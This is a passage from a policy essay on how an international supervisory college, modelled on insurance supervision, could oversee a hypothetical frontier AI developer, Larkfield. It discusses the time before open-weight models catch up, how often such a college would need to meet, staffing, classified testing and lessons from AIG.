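Larkfield keeps its weights secret, but other developers will soon publish the weights of models that are about as good. Estimates of the delay vary with the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of capabilities and puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best model on public sale in early December. On cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI is six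 to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

AISI's shorter figure comes from tests of single skills. The longer one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks with no active defenders, so neither measures exactly what an open model could do against a well-protected company. But some attacks on real software are already cheap. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

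A college for Larkfield could therefore delay a dangerous capability more easily than it could prevent one. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a college could give them more time by monitoring models before release. If Larkfield's staff had been using a model for three months before it went on sale, members who knew about it from the start would have seven to ten months to prepare for an open copy instead of four to seven. If a developer publishes its weights, members would need to object before publication, because they could not restrict access afterwards.

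### Models that change between meetings

An insurance college must meet at least once a year, but annual meetings would be far too infrequent for overseeing an AI developer. Suppose Larkfield's college meets each January and the company releases a model with a dangerous new hacking skill in February. By AISI's estimate, open models would match that skill between June and September, four to seven months before the next meeting.

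According to AISI, models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour. By 2025 they completed more than 40 per cent. CyberScoop reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

This problem is easier to fix than most of the others. Insurance colleges can already meet at short notice, and Larkfield's college could meet whenever staff began using a stronger model. Between meetings, a small permanent team could follow the company week by week.

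A dedicated team for each frontier developer is feasible because there are so few of them. The Federal Reserve has used teams of 15 to 20 people for large banks, and teams of that size for five developers would require 75 to 100 people. Insurance supervisors, by comparison, need colleges for 59 international groups. The AI Office could not staff these teams alone, since its 40 safety staff would come to eight per developer, but six authorities could share the work. Having so few developers is also a drawback, because each matters enormously to its home country and a supervisor with only five companies to watch may get too close to them.

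### Official secrets and national champions

CAISI may know things about Larkfield 5 that it cannot tell the other members, because some American tests are classified. Larkfield's college could have a smaller core of countries that already share intelligence. But that would probably mean the Five Eyes, which would leave out the AI Office, the member with the strongest legal powers. CAISI could instead share only a test's conclusion, such as whether the model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The AI Office could then run its own test, but it would have to rely on CAISI's conclusion in the meantime.

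CAISI may also hesitate to act against an American champion, because the United States would bear most of the losses from holding back Larkfield 5 but only part of the damage from a disaster. This conflict of interest is smaller than it was at CBL, though, because Americans would suffer from many of the worst AI accidents, which gives their government a selfish reason to prevent them. Rivalry with China could matter more, because officials who think a pause would let Chinese developers catch up will be more reluctant to support one. Other members can't change these incentives, but they can rely less on the lead's opinion by examining the test results and logs themselves.

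### Three questions from AIG

As lead supervisor, CAISI would lack power over Larkfield as a whole. It could not examine the company or demand a plan from it without permission, whereas AIG's lead supervisor could at least do both with the parent company. The college cannot give CAISI these powers, because only American law can grant them to an American agency. The AI Office's control over the European market is a partial substitute. It is most useful against a developer with many European customers and least useful against one that keeps its best model for internal use.

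A college needs to see what happens in the unit that creates the risk. AIG's supervisors had examined the derivatives unit and misjudged it. At Larkfield the danger is in the work that staff do with Larkfield 5, and the host authorities would see little of this in the accounts of the Irish and Singaporean companies. Britain could learn more because the London researchers use the model, but they would have to talk to AISI voluntarily. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a developer that lets them in. Larkfield might be less willing, and the college could not compel it to give access.

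A college also depends on its members acting on warnings, and AIG's lead supervisor never followed up the one from Texas. Larkfield's college could guard against such inaction by settling some responses in advance. For instance, Larkfield might agree that if a model reached the internet by mistake, the company would stop all similar tests until a joint team had checked them. CAISI might promise a written answer within ten days to any member that raised a serious concern. Neither promise would be enforceable, and Larkfield would be most tempted to break its own when stopping was expensive. If it did, the AI Office would have to decide whether to restrict Larkfield 4, which Europeans use every day, because of what the company was doing with a different model in San Francisco.
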